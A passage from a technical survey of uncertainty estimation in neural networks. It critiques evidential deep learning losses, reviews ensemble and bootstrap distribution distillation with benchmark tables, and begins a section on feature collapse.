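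Carlotti and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the roles of the three factors. Removing the density lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 50%, which is chance, while removing the classifier's probabilities left it unchanged at 90.0% against CIFAR-100 and 96.9% against SVHN. The Dirichlet therefore adds nothing to the OOD ranking, which comes entirely from the Gaussian density.

Removing n did not change the ranking either, because n multiplies every pseudo-count by the same factor, but it did change the predicted probabilities. Without n, the evidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was too small to outweigh the prior, and the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, rose from 0.10 to 0.77. On CIFAR-100 images, the squared distance between the predictions and a uniform distribution was almost 0 without n and 0.33 with it. A larger training set thus also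 increases the evidence for any unfamiliar input whose estimated density is too high.

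## Why evidential losses do not yield faithful epistemic uncertainty

Evidential losses train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, but the training data contain only labels. A label gives some information about the class probabilities but none about how accurate the network's estimates of them are. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers showed that, as a result, most of the classification losses described so far are minimized on a familiar input when the precision S equals the number of classes plus 1/λ, regardless of the size of the training set.

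### Two requirements, tested on a coin

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, reduced the problem to a coin with an unknown probability of heads. The learner sees N tosses and outputs a second-order distribution over that probability. They called a loss appropriate if the output that minimizes it on the observed tosses meets two requirements:

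- Averaged over the possible tosses, its uncertainty never rises as N grows, and at some point it falls.
- As N goes to infinity, the output shrinks to a single point at the true probability.

A Bayesian with a flat prior behaves this way. The posterior is Dir(8, 4) after 7 heads in 10 tosses and Dir(701, 301) after 700 heads in 1,000.

The simplest evidential losses average an ordinary loss over the output distribution. If 7 of 10 tosses are heads, the averaged cross-entropy is 0.664 for Dir(7, 3) and 0.616 for Dir(70, 30), and it approaches 0.611 as the concentrations grow in the same proportion. The best output is a point mass at 70% because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a spread of values is never lower than the loss at their mean. The same point mass is the best output for 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. After a single toss that lands heads, the best output is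 complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

Evidential methods counter this with a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues point out that the penalty applies to every training example, whereas a Bayesian prior counts once for the whole dataset. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to the number of tosses, and the data never outweigh it. The optimum also depends on the coin's bias. A flat output has an averaged cross-entropy of 1 nat. Concentrating the output on the true probability lowers this by 0.94 nats for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, but by only 0.31 nats for a fair coin, even if its fairness is beyond doubt. Bengs and colleagues suggest reading a flat output for the fair coin as "knowing the prediction does not matter".

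They give two theorems about the penalized loss. If λ is above one bound, the output does not shrink to a point as N grows, which violates the second requirement. If λ is below another bound, the output is a point mass at every N, which violates the first. They acknowledge that some values of λ might lie between the bounds.

Shen and colleagues later found an error in both proofs, which set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0 when it is minus infinity. The penalty depends on the output's entropy. A normal density with standard deviation σ has an entropy of ln σ + 1.42, so the penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero, while the averaged loss improves only by a finite amount. The best output therefore has nonzero width for any positive λ. According to Shen and colleagues, the theorem about small λ no longer holds, but the conclusion of the other theorem extends to every positive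 λ, so the penalized loss still fails the second requirement.

Bengs and colleagues also ran a simulation with the squared error as the averaged loss. The table shows the entropy, in bits, of the best output for a fair coin, averaged over 10 runs. They divided the range of probabilities into 1,000 bins, so a flat output has an entropy of 9.97 bits and a point mass has an entropy of 0.

| λ | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
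|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

They cite the zero entropy at small λ and the remaining entropy at large λ as support for the theorems. But for λ of 0.1 and above, the entropy falls steadily as N grows, consistent with the first requirement. The entropy values closely match those of a bell-shaped density with variance λ/(2N), which would result from a single penalty for the whole dataset. With one penalty per example, as in the loss they analyse, the variance would not depend on N. The simulation therefore seems to have used a different loss that behaves much like Bayesian updating, so its results are weak evidence for the theorems.

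### Scoring rules for second-order beliefs

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether a better loss might still exist, starting from the theory of ordinary probability forecasts. A loss is a proper scoring rule if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Cross-entropy is strictly proper. A forecaster who thinks rain has a probability of 70% expects a loss of 0.611 from reporting 70%, 0.693 from reporting 50% and 0.765 from reporting 90%. This property lets ordinary classifiers learn class probabilities from labels alone.

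For second-order predictions, suppose that a forecaster believes Q and reports Q̂. The expected loss is

R(Q̂, Q) = E_{π∼Q} E_{y∼π} [L(Q̂, y)]

Here π is a vector of class probabilities drawn from Q, and y is a label drawn from π. The loss is proper if the report Q̂ = Q minimizes R, and strictly proper if it is the only minimizer.

The main difficulty is that no loss computed from labels can be strictly proper under this definition. Since L depends only on the report and the label, the expected loss R equals Σ_k π̄_k L(Q̂, k), where π̄ is the mean of Q. Someone who believes Dir(1, 1) and someone who believes Dir(100, 100) have the same π̄, so they have the same expected loss for every report. The same report is therefore best for both, although the first knows almost nothing about the coin and the second knows a lot.

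Bengs and colleagues aimed to prove the stronger claim that two broad groups of losses are not even proper. One group consists of continuous losses that are lower exactly when the report gives the correct label a higher mean probability. The proof compares an honest report with a claim of complete certainty about class A. If the forecaster gives class B only a small mean probability, the false claim reduces the loss on the frequent A labels and increases it only on the rare B labels, so the false claim should have the lower expected loss.

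As stated in the January 2023 preprint, this part of the theorem appears too strong. The squared error of the mean prediction belongs to the group, but it is proper. If the believed mean probability of class B is m, falsely claiming certainty about A raises the expected loss by m². An honest report minimizes the expected loss, but so does any other report with the same mean. This exception does not help evidential learning, because the loss ignores how widely the distribution spreads around its mean.

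The other group consists of losses that pull strongly towards flat outputs. With two classes, the theorem's conditions imply that one report has a lower loss than another whichever label appears, so a forecaster would never make the worse report, even if it was honest. For example, under the penalized cross-entropy with λ = 1, a forecaster who believes Dir(100, 100) has a loss of 2.62 from reporting it and 0.93 from reporting Dir(1.5, 1.5), whether the coin lands heads or tails.

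Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups do not cover every possible loss. They also prove a version of the theorem for regression and show that the loss used in deep evidential regression meets its conditions.

They attribute the problem to a missing level in the data. To learn a distribution over probability vectors in the usual way, a network would need a sample of such vectors, but none exists because the true class probabilities at an input are constant. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences the result. Shen and colleagues object that the theorem covers only losses computed from labels. If a researcher can construct a second-order target by other means, for example from several trained networks, another network can learn it by minimizing a KL divergence.

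### Retraining as a reference

The requirements for the coin describe how uncertainty should change, but not how large it should be for a given dataset. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference for this. The reference distribution for an input x is the distribution of predictions we would get for x if we drew many training sets of size N from the same source and trained an ordinary network on each. It is wide if the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set, and it normally narrows as N grows.

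Jürgens and colleagues present the reference distribution as a pragmatic standard for comparing evidential and ordinary networks of the same design, not as the true epistemic uncertainty. It depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimizer. It is also too narrow in regions the training data don't cover if networks of one design all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, because their predictions then agree. Estimating it properly requires fresh datasets, which are available only in simulations.

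They compared this reference with two families of losses, which they call inner and outer. An inner loss, such as the plug-in losses of Hayta and colleagues or the likelihood in deep evidential regression, applies to the average prediction. An outer loss, which most evidential classifiers use, is averaged over the second-order distribution.

Without a regularizer, an inner loss has many solutions both in classification, where it does not depend on S, and in regression with the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. For counts, where the second-order distribution is a gamma distribution over the rate, the solution is unique, but it still does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Averaging over the rate gives a negative binomial distribution for the counts, and training selects the gamma distribution whose negative binomial fits the data best. The width of the gamma distribution therefore describes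 extra variation in the counts.

Jürgens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible network can minimize an unregularized outer loss by predicting a point mass at every training input. This extends the coin result to networks that take inputs, and to regression and count data.

The regularizer prevents both outcomes, but it introduces another arbitrary quantity. Jürgens and colleagues rewrote the penalized loss as a constrained problem in which the network minimizes the unpenalized loss while λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over all training points, which they call an uncertainty budget. If the budget is too small, the output cannot match the reference distribution everywhere. From this they derive a theorem that, for any source of data, the output differs from the reference for some value of λ and some input. The theorem is rather weak because it does not rule out that a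 carefully chosen λ would work.

They tested both families in a simulation with two classes. The inputs x were uniform between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of class 1 was

0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx)

which lies between 50% and 90%. The labels are therefore noisy, and learning the curve precisely takes many examples. The networks had two hidden layers with 32 units. For training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they estimated the reference by retraining an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets. They evaluated all networks for x between 0 and 1, so half of the range had no training data.

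With the outer loss and no regularizer, the 95% interval was extremely narrow at every sample size. Adding an entropy bonus with weight λ = 0.01 widened it, but it was still far from the reference, especially in the half without data. The inner loss gave wider intervals in the example shown, but results varied greatly between runs on the same dataset.

They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They computed it at 100 points for six values of λ between 0 and 0.5. The gap remained relatively high both with and without training data nearby, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference. This is better evidence against regularization than the theorem because it covers a range of λ, although only on a one-dimensional problem.

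They also trained 40 networks from different starting weights on the same 1,000 examples, for up to 15,000 epochs. With the unregularized outer loss, both concentration parameters were still growing at the end, as the theorem predicts, so the epistemic uncertainty of such a network depends on when training stops. Regularization slowed the growth considerably.

### The exact optimum

Shen and colleagues derived the output that the penalized loss favours, for every λ. The derivation takes only a few lines. Write η(x) for the true label probabilities at an input x, Q for the output distribution and P₀ for the flat Dirichlet. Averaged over the possible labels, the loss at x is

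−Σ_k η_k(x) E_Q[ln π_k] + λ E_Q[ln Q(π) − ln P₀(π)]

Taking λ out as a factor and combining the logarithms gives

λ E_Q[ln Q(π) − ln(P₀(π) · Π_k π_k^(η_k(x)/λ))]

The product inside the last logarithm is proportional to a Dirichlet density with concentrations 1 + η_k(x)/λ. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore

λ · KL(Q ‖ Dir(1 + η(x)/λ))

A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so this Dirichlet is the unique optimum. It does not depend on the number of training examples. The table below shows the optimum for η = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), whose true entropy is 0.802 nats.

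| λ | Optimal output | S | Predicted probabilities | Mean entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Dir(7001, 2001, 1001) | 10,003 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.802 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | Dir(71, 21, 11) | 103 | 69%, 20%, 11% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | Dir(8, 3, 2) | 13 | 62%, 23%, 15% | 0.854 | 0.071 |
| 1 | Dir(1.7, 1.2, 1.1) | 4 | 42.5%, 30%, 27.5% | 0.871 | 0.209 |

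With λ = 0.01, the optimum is Dir(71, 21, 11) whether the network was trained on a thousand examples or a million. A Bayesian with a flat prior would reach the same distribution after observing 100 labels at this input, split 70, 20 and 10. So 1/λ takes the place of the number of observations, and the researcher chooses it before training. This choice also changes the aleatoric estimate, which should depend only on the data.

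The optimal S is K + 1/λ at every input, so it is the same for common and rare kinds of training example. Mutual information varies only a little. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.010 for the ambiguous input in the table and 0.008 for an input that always has the same label. The difference comes from label ambiguity, because both inputs have the same S.

Bengs and colleagues suggested that λ could shrink as the dataset grows, but noted that the researcher would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. Another problem is that, by the formula, setting λ = 1/N makes S equal to K + N at every input, as if all N training examples had been observations of that input.

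The same optimum applies to belief matching, posterior networks and prior networks trained with the reverse KL divergence. Shen and colleagues showed that the three methods' losses on training inputs are equivalent, with the prior networks' β equal to 1/λ. The earlier 60/40 example, where the reverse KL with β = 100 gave Dir(61, 41), follows the same formula. Charpentier and colleagues used a weight of 10⁻⁵ for posterior networks, which corresponds to 100,000 observations at every familiar input, while the whole CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images. Posterior networks scale their evidence with the number of examples, but the encoder can offset this by spreading the features out.

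The theorem also extends to the loss that natural posterior networks use for regression and counts. For the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, the optimum has no simple formula, but it again depends only on λ and the label probabilities. Shen and colleagues analyse this loss with a penalty on the evidence for all classes, whereas the original penalty excludes the correct class. The optimum with the original penalty also does not depend on the number of examples, as the earlier calculation for two equally frequent classes showed.

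To test the prediction, Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on datasets of increasing size and measured accuracy and average mutual information on a fixed test set. Accuracy rose, but mutual information stayed almost constant. They found the same on artificial data drawn from three Gaussian clusters. In both settings, the average aleatoric estimate changed with λ, as in the table.

### Evidence as an energy score

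These results leave open why evidential networks often detect OOD inputs well. Shen and colleagues explain it by comparing them with an energy-based detector that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020. This detector uses the logits o_k of an ordinary classifier to compute the energy

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(o_k)

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, whereas the energy depends on their overall level. Shen and colleagues use a version that also trains the classifier for this score. Its loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty on familiar inputs whose energy is above a chosen threshold and on outliers whose energy is below a second, higher threshold. At test time, a high energy marks an input as unfamiliar.

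If a Dirichlet network uses exponentiated logits as its concentrations, the sum in this formula is S, so the energy is −ln S. An evidential loss pushes S towards roughly 1/λ on familiar inputs, which gives an energy of about ln λ. Prior networks also push S towards K on outliers, which gives an energy of about −ln K. With ten classes, the energy on outliers is about −2.3. The energy on familiar inputs is about −4.6 when λ = 0.01 and −9.2 when λ = 0.0001, so the gap is three times as wide with the smaller λ.

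This suggests that a smaller λ should make detection easier, and experiments support this. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and averaged the AUROC over four OOD sets: house numbers, clothing, TinyImageNet and distorted CIFAR-10 images. Performance generally improved as λ decreased and tended to be best at the smallest value, which corresponds to 10,000 observations per input. If S measured knowledge, the best λ should instead be the one that matches the information in the dataset.

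They also trained networks without the Dirichlet, using the squared difference between ln α and a fixed target as the loss. With three classes and λ = 0.01, the target for an example of class 1 is (ln 101, 0, 0). These networks detected OOD images and ambiguous images about as well as the originals. The two losses do differ for ambiguous inputs. When an input belongs equally often to two of the three classes, the new loss is minimized at about α = (10, 10, 1), so S is 21 instead of 103 and ambiguity lowers the evidence. This difference would hardly show in the results because most CIFAR-10 images have clear labels. The experiment supports the view that OOD detection depends on the level of S and not on the exact evidential loss.

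The comparison with the energy loss explains what evidential training aims for on familiar inputs better than it explains how unfamiliar inputs are detected. The energy loss has a term for outliers, whereas most evidential methods train without them. Their loss raises S on familiar inputs, but nothing in it keeps S low elsewhere. On the artificial clusters, belief matching failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar regions with either its own loss or the replacement, and adding outliers or a density model made the two distinguishable. On real images, however, belief matching did well without these additions. Jürgens and colleagues hypothesize that evidential scores act as estimates of the density in feature space, and say that this needs more research.

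### From the optimum to trained networks

The theorem describes the best possible output for a network that can produce any Dirichlet and is trained on the true label distribution. Real networks have finite data and training time, so their S can differ from K + 1/λ.

The conclusion still holds when the only change is that the data are finite. In a typical image dataset, each training image appears once with one label. A flexible network that minimizes the loss outputs 1 + 1/λ for that label and 1 for every other class, so S is again K + 1/λ for every training image. Limits on flexibility and training time matter more. A network may fit common kinds of input sooner than rare ones and reach a high S on them first. Meinert and colleagues found a similar effect in regression, where convergence speed affected the evidence. Such a score could be useful, but it would change with the optimizer and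 the length of training.

The theorem does not cover every evidential method. It leaves out the forward KL divergence, but the best fit there also depends only on β and the label probabilities, not on the number of examples. Shen and colleagues exclude the variant Fisher-EDL because its likelihood depends on the network's own output. They expect it to fit some other arbitrary target and report that it did not stand out in their tests. The theorem also does not cover deep evidential regression, which has the separate problem that its parameters are not unique.

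The density-informed pseudo-counts of Carlotti and colleagues avoid the problem because they include the number of examples outside the loss, so the evidence can grow with the dataset if the density estimate is good.

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a single set of weights, which Malinin and Gales justified as a simplification. They argue that without variation between plausible networks, the spread of the output has no statistical meaning. An ensemble has this variation, and no loss term fixes the amount of variation in advance. This does not prove that an ensemble's spread is correct. Shen and colleagues assume that with more data, the networks come to agree on familiar inputs and continue to disagree on unfamiliar ones.

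### Ranking inputs without an absolute scale

Defenders of evidential learning can reply that most applications never use the absolute value of the uncertainty. OOD detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, and a researcher can set the threshold on held-out data. Jürgens and colleagues accept this point and think it probably explains why evidential methods perform well on such tasks.

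The defence works when the order of the scores is tested directly, as in OOD detection against a relevant set of unfamiliar inputs. It is weaker for inputs that resemble the training data. The optimum has the same S for all of these inputs, so differences in S come from incomplete training or limits of the network. Differences in mutual information also come from ambiguity. A high score on a familiar input is therefore poor evidence that labelling more inputs like it would help.

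Some decisions also depend on the absolute size of the uncertainty. A researcher deciding whether to collect more data needs the uncertainty to fall as the dataset grows. Comparing two models requires a score of 0.07 to mean the same for both, but in the table above, the score for the same state of knowledge is 0.071 with λ = 0.1 and 0.010 with λ = 0.01. Dividing a single prediction's total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts has the same problem, because λ changes both parts.

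## Distilling an ensemble into one Dirichlet network

A Dirichlet network trained only on labels has no data showing how wide its distribution should be, so the researcher's choice of λ sets the width. An ensemble can supply this data through distillation, which means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of other networks, its teachers. The student is usually trained on the teachers' average prediction, which preserves much of their accuracy but none of the disagreement between them. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) instead trains a Dirichlet network on the teachers' separate predictions. This method needs many networks during training but only one forward pass for each prediction afterwards.

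### The precision that a set of predictions implies

For each training input, M teachers give M probability vectors π^(1) to π^(M). The method treats them as draws from an unknown Dirichlet and trains the student to output the Dirichlet under which they are most likely:

L = −(1/M) Σ_m ln Dir(π^(m); α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives one condition for each class k:

ψ(α_k) − ψ(S) = (1/M) Σ_m ln π_k^(m)

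The right side is the teachers' average log-probability for class k. Suppose five teachers each classify two inputs as A or B, and their average probability for A is 70% on both inputs.

| | Teachers' probabilities for A | Best-fitting Dirichlet | S | Mutual information, ensemble | Mutual information, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 68%, 69%, 70%, 71%, 72% | Dir(734, 315) | 1,049 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
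| Input 2 | 30%, 55%, 75%, 93%, 97% | Dir(1.95, 0.82) | 2.8 | 0.161 | 0.143 |

For input 2, S is close to 2, its value for a flat Dirichlet. The student's target for S therefore depends on how much the teachers disagree about that input, and no λ in the loss fixes it in advance. If a larger training set makes the teachers agree more, S rises. The negative results about losses computed from labels do not apply, because the targets here are probability vectors.

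### Distilling 100 networks

The fit is hard to achieve. On training images, almost all the teachers give the correct class a probability near 100%, so their predictions lie in a corner of the simplex. An untrained student's density is centred in the middle of the simplex, with almost no probability mass in the corners. Malinin and colleagues therefore divided the logits of both the teachers and the student by a temperature T that starts high and falls to 1 during training. For the logits (10, 0, 0), the first class has a probability of 99.99% at T = 1 but only 79% at T = 5. They found this temperature annealing essential for good training.

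The first test of the method used an artificial dataset of three noisy spirals, with 100 networks as teachers. The student's error rate was 12.5%, compared with 12.4% for the ensemble and 13.2% for an average single network. It also separated overlapping classes from unfamiliar regions, but only near the data. Farther away, it had patches of low epistemic uncertainty where the ensemble's was high. The student was trained only on the teachers' predictions at training points, where teachers tend to disagree least, and nothing in the loss made it extrapolate as they did.

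Malinin and colleagues fixed this by sampling a ring of extra points around the spirals and training the student on the ensemble's predictions there. Prior networks also need extra inputs, but the researcher has to designate them as unfamiliar and give them a flat target. In distillation, the ensemble's predictions are the target, so the extra inputs can be any mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) points out that they also need no labels.

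The image experiments used 100 VGG-16 networks per dataset. The auxiliary images came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 student and from CIFAR-10 for the others. The table shows AUROC. The score is entropy for the single network and the student trained on the average, and mutual information for the rest.

| Training set | OOD set | Single network | Student of the average | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, auxiliary images | Ensemble |
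|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.3% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9% | 86.9% | 88.8% | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.6% | 73.8% | 83.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 70.5% | 68.5% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 67.5% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 75.3% | 78.8% |

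The gains were largest on CIFAR-100, where the Dirichlet student recovered about 60% of the ensemble's lead over a single network, and 85% to 90% with auxiliary images. Part of this gain came from the second-order output. On LSUN, the same student scored 80.6% when inputs were ranked by entropy and 83.8% when they were ranked by mutual information. The student's error rate on CIFAR-100 was 27.9%, compared with 30.4% for a single network and 26.3% for the ensemble.

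The student's scores matched the teachers' less well in size than in order. On unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 student was consistently more uncertain than its teachers. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the teachers' predictions there may form several clusters or a crescent, which a Dirichlet cannot represent. Maximum likelihood would then favour a Dirichlet wide enough to cover all of them. They propose mixtures of Dirichlets as a possible remedy.

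Auxiliary images, like a prior network's outlier set, cover only some of the possible unfamiliar inputs. The student has an advantage over a prior network because it beat a single network in most of these tests even without auxiliary images. But it is not guaranteed to reproduce the ensemble's disagreement on inputs unlike those used for distillation.

### Noise in place of separate networks

*Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) removes the separate ensemble. Its network computes an input's features once, then runs the output layer several times, each time multiplying the features by fresh random noise with a mean of 1. These noisy passes act as teachers for the student, a pass without noise whose exponentiated logits are the Dirichlet concentrations. The training loss combines cross-entropy on the noisy predictions with a KL divergence that moves the student's Dirichlet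 towards one fitted to those predictions. Teachers and student share all their weights, so the only extra computation comes from running the output layer repeatedly.

On CIFAR-100, this network reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary network and 79.3% for an ensemble of five. Its calibration error was 2.5%, compared with 12.0% for the ordinary network. It took 2.3 milliseconds per image, and the ensemble took 11.5. With mutual information as the score, its AUROC was 80.0% on LSUN and 81.2% on SVHN, while the ensemble's was 79.2% and 85.0%.

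The aleatoric part of its uncertainty detected SVHN better than the epistemic part (87.7% versus 81.2%), so the method did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty as intended. The source of the spread is also questionable. The noise's effect on a prediction depends on what the network has learned, but the researcher chooses the noise's strength, and nothing ties that strength to the number of training examples.

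Fathullah and Gales also trained five of these networks and distilled their Dirichlets into one student. With mutual information as the OOD detection score, the student reached 86.4% on LSUN and 87.6% on SVHN, higher than the ordinary ensemble on both. Its accuracy was 77.7%. The detection results are promising, but training the student again requires an ensemble.

### Teachers trained on subsets of the data

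Shen and colleagues wanted the spread to reflect how much the predictions depend on the training data. They drew 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training set, trained a network on each and distilled the networks into one Dirichlet student. They call this bootstrap distillation and present it as a practical approximation to the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which requires a fresh dataset for every network.

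The subsets overlap heavily, which reduces the spread of their estimates. For a simple average of N numbers, estimates from random 80% subsets have only a quarter of the variance of estimates from fresh sets of N numbers. The spread would still shrink at the right rate as N grows, but S would be about four times too large. In neural networks, random differences in training add to the spread, so the overall error in scale is hard to predict.

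Shen and colleagues then repeated their test of uncertainty against training set size with bootstrap distillation. Mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike with the evidential methods. This establishes the direction of the change, but not that the values are correct. They leave a proof for large neural networks to later work.

They also compared nine methods on OOD detection. The table shows AUROC for seven of them when trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, with mutual information as the score.

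| Method | SVHN | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Distorted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, reverse KL | 72.6% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| Standard evidential learning | 96.2% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 98.7% |
| Belief matching | 97.5% | 93.6% | 87.4% | 98.8% |
| PostNet | 94.4% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 96.8% |
| Self-distribution distillation | 89.1% | 87.9% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Ensemble distribution distillation | 95.8% | 92.7% | 89.0% | 95.7% |
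| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2% | 94.4% | 89.6% | 98.2% |

Belief matching, which needs only one training run, scores close to bootstrap distillation. The methods differed more on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the same kinds of OOD images, ensemble distribution distillation scored 75.7%, prior networks and belief matching 70.6% each, and standard evidential learning 66.9%. Shen and colleagues report that bootstrap distillation also did well on CIFAR-100.

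In tests by Shen and colleagues, self-distribution distillation averaged only 58.8% on CIFAR-100 and fell to 31.6%, far below chance, on distorted images. However, their version differed from that of Fathullah and Gales, who trained the teachers and student together. Shen and colleagues first trained a network with dropout, then collected 100 noisy predictions per image and distilled them into a student.

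For selective classification, Shen and colleagues tested whether entropy was higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential learning | 89.9% | 89.7% | 62.9% | 84.5% |
| Fisher-EDL | 88.2% | 90.4% | 55.9% | 85.8% |
| Belief matching | 88.7% | 90.1% | 54.3% | 81.8% |
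| Self-distribution distillation | 89.1% | 89.4% | 61.0% | 83.4% |
| Ensemble distribution distillation | 89.4% | 89.8% | 65.0% | 83.0% |
| Bootstrap distillation | 89.4% | 90.3% | 65.4% | 83.2% |

Fisher-EDL has the highest AUROC on both datasets, so the AUROC figures do not support Shen and colleagues' view that distillation has a clear advantage here too. Ensemble distribution distillation and bootstrap distillation have the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, at least two points above every other method. A model with fewer errors may still be the better choice when it can abstain, even if its AUROC is lower. The comparison leaves out the undistilled ensembles, so it does not show how much performance the students lost.

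### Why many classes cause trouble

Fathullah and Gales could not use ensemble distribution distillation on CIFAR-100 with their architecture, DenseNet, because the teachers were so confident on the training images that distillation became unstable. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced a similar failure to the average log-probabilities in the loss. When the concentrations are exponentiated logits, the gradient for logit o_k is

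∂L/∂o_k = α_k [ψ(α_k) − ψ(S) − (1/M) Σ_m ln π_k^(m)]

In one analysis, the student starts with a flat Dirichlet, and the teachers give 99.99% to one class and divide the rest evenly among the others. With 1,000 classes, the gradient is −7.5 for the likely class and +8.6 for each of the other 999. The likely class accounts for less than 0.1% of the total gradient, compared with half under ordinary cross-entropy. Training therefore goes almost entirely into modelling the probabilities of the other classes, each around one in ten million.

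Ryabinin and colleagues replaced the separate predictions with a single target, a proxy Dirichlet. Its mean comes from the ensemble's average prediction π̄, and its precision from an approximate formula:

S_proxy = (K − 1) / (2 Σ_k π̄_k [ln π̄_k − (1/M) Σ_m ln π_k^(m)])

The sum is the average KL divergence from π̄ to the teachers' predictions, so more disagreement gives a smaller S. For the two inputs in the earlier example, the formula gives 1,049 and 2.3, close to the exact values of 1,049 and 2.8. The student minimizes the reverse KL divergence to this target, because the forward version has the same gradient problem as the likelihood. This is similar to the loss of a reverse-KL prior network, except that the target precision varies with the ensemble's disagreement instead of being a constant β.

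To stabilize training further, Ryabinin and colleagues add 1 to every target concentration. This turns the target for input 2 into Dir(2.6, 1.7) and raises its S from 2.3 to 4.3. With 1,000 classes, it adds 1,000 to every S. The order of the precisions stays the same, which is mainly what they wanted, but inputs on which the ensemble members disagree strongly look more certain than the ensemble's predictions imply.

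They tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on English–German translation, where the model chooses each piece of text from about 40,000 options. Training did not begin to converge with either the original loss or the forward KL. With the proxy target, the students outperformed single networks trained from scratch, and their uncertainty estimates were competitive with the ensemble's.

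### Regression

*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends the method to regression. Each teacher predicts the mean and precision (inverse variance) of a normal distribution, and the student fits a Normal-Wishart distribution to these pairs. The Normal-Wishart is the multivariate counterpart of the distribution in deep evidential regression, whose likelihood does not determine how the variance splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The teachers' predictions can determine the split, because differences between their means show the epistemic part directly.

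### The cost of the teachers

Distillation reduces the computation needed for prediction, but the whole ensemble must still be trained. Bootstrap distillation with 100 networks, each trained on an 80% subset of the data, takes roughly as much computation as 80 ordinary training runs, plus the student's own training. A standard deep ensemble takes five runs. Shen and colleagues did not report training times, but when they varied the number of teachers between 5 and 100, OOD detection improved with more teachers, especially on CIFAR-100. Using fewer teachers to save computation therefore makes detection worse. The method suits a model that will make very many predictions after being trained once, and is less attractive for one that needs frequent retraining.

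Drawing the teachers from a single long training run can avoid at least the need to store them. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a sampling method that adds noise to gradient descent, so that the weights keep moving among plausible values. This gives about 100,000 models, too many to store, so the student learns from them as the run produces them.

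Researchers are still looking for forms of distillation that need less compute or are more flexible. *GNN's Uncertainty Quantification using Self-Distillation* (2025) adds a classifier after every hidden layer of a network for graph data and trains the others to match the deepest one. This requires only one network, but it loses the independently trained teachers whose disagreement made the target meaningful. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) keeps the ensemble and distils it into a latent factor model, which describes many related outputs through a few shared random factors. These shared factors can represent whether the teachers' errors on two inputs tend to occur together, which a Dirichlet student cannot do because it treats each input separately.

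## Feature collapse and distance-preserving feature extractors

Distance-aware methods need no teacher models, but they work only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs features unlike those of the training data, which ordinary training does not ensure. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named the failure to do this "feature collapse" in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

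### How a classifier discards a direction

In their example, an input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random errors. Since x₂ does not affect the label, a feature extractor that outputs only x₁ loses no accuracy. But it gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same feature, so any score computed from the feature is the same for both, even though (1, 1000) is far outside the training data, where x₂ almost never exceeds 4.

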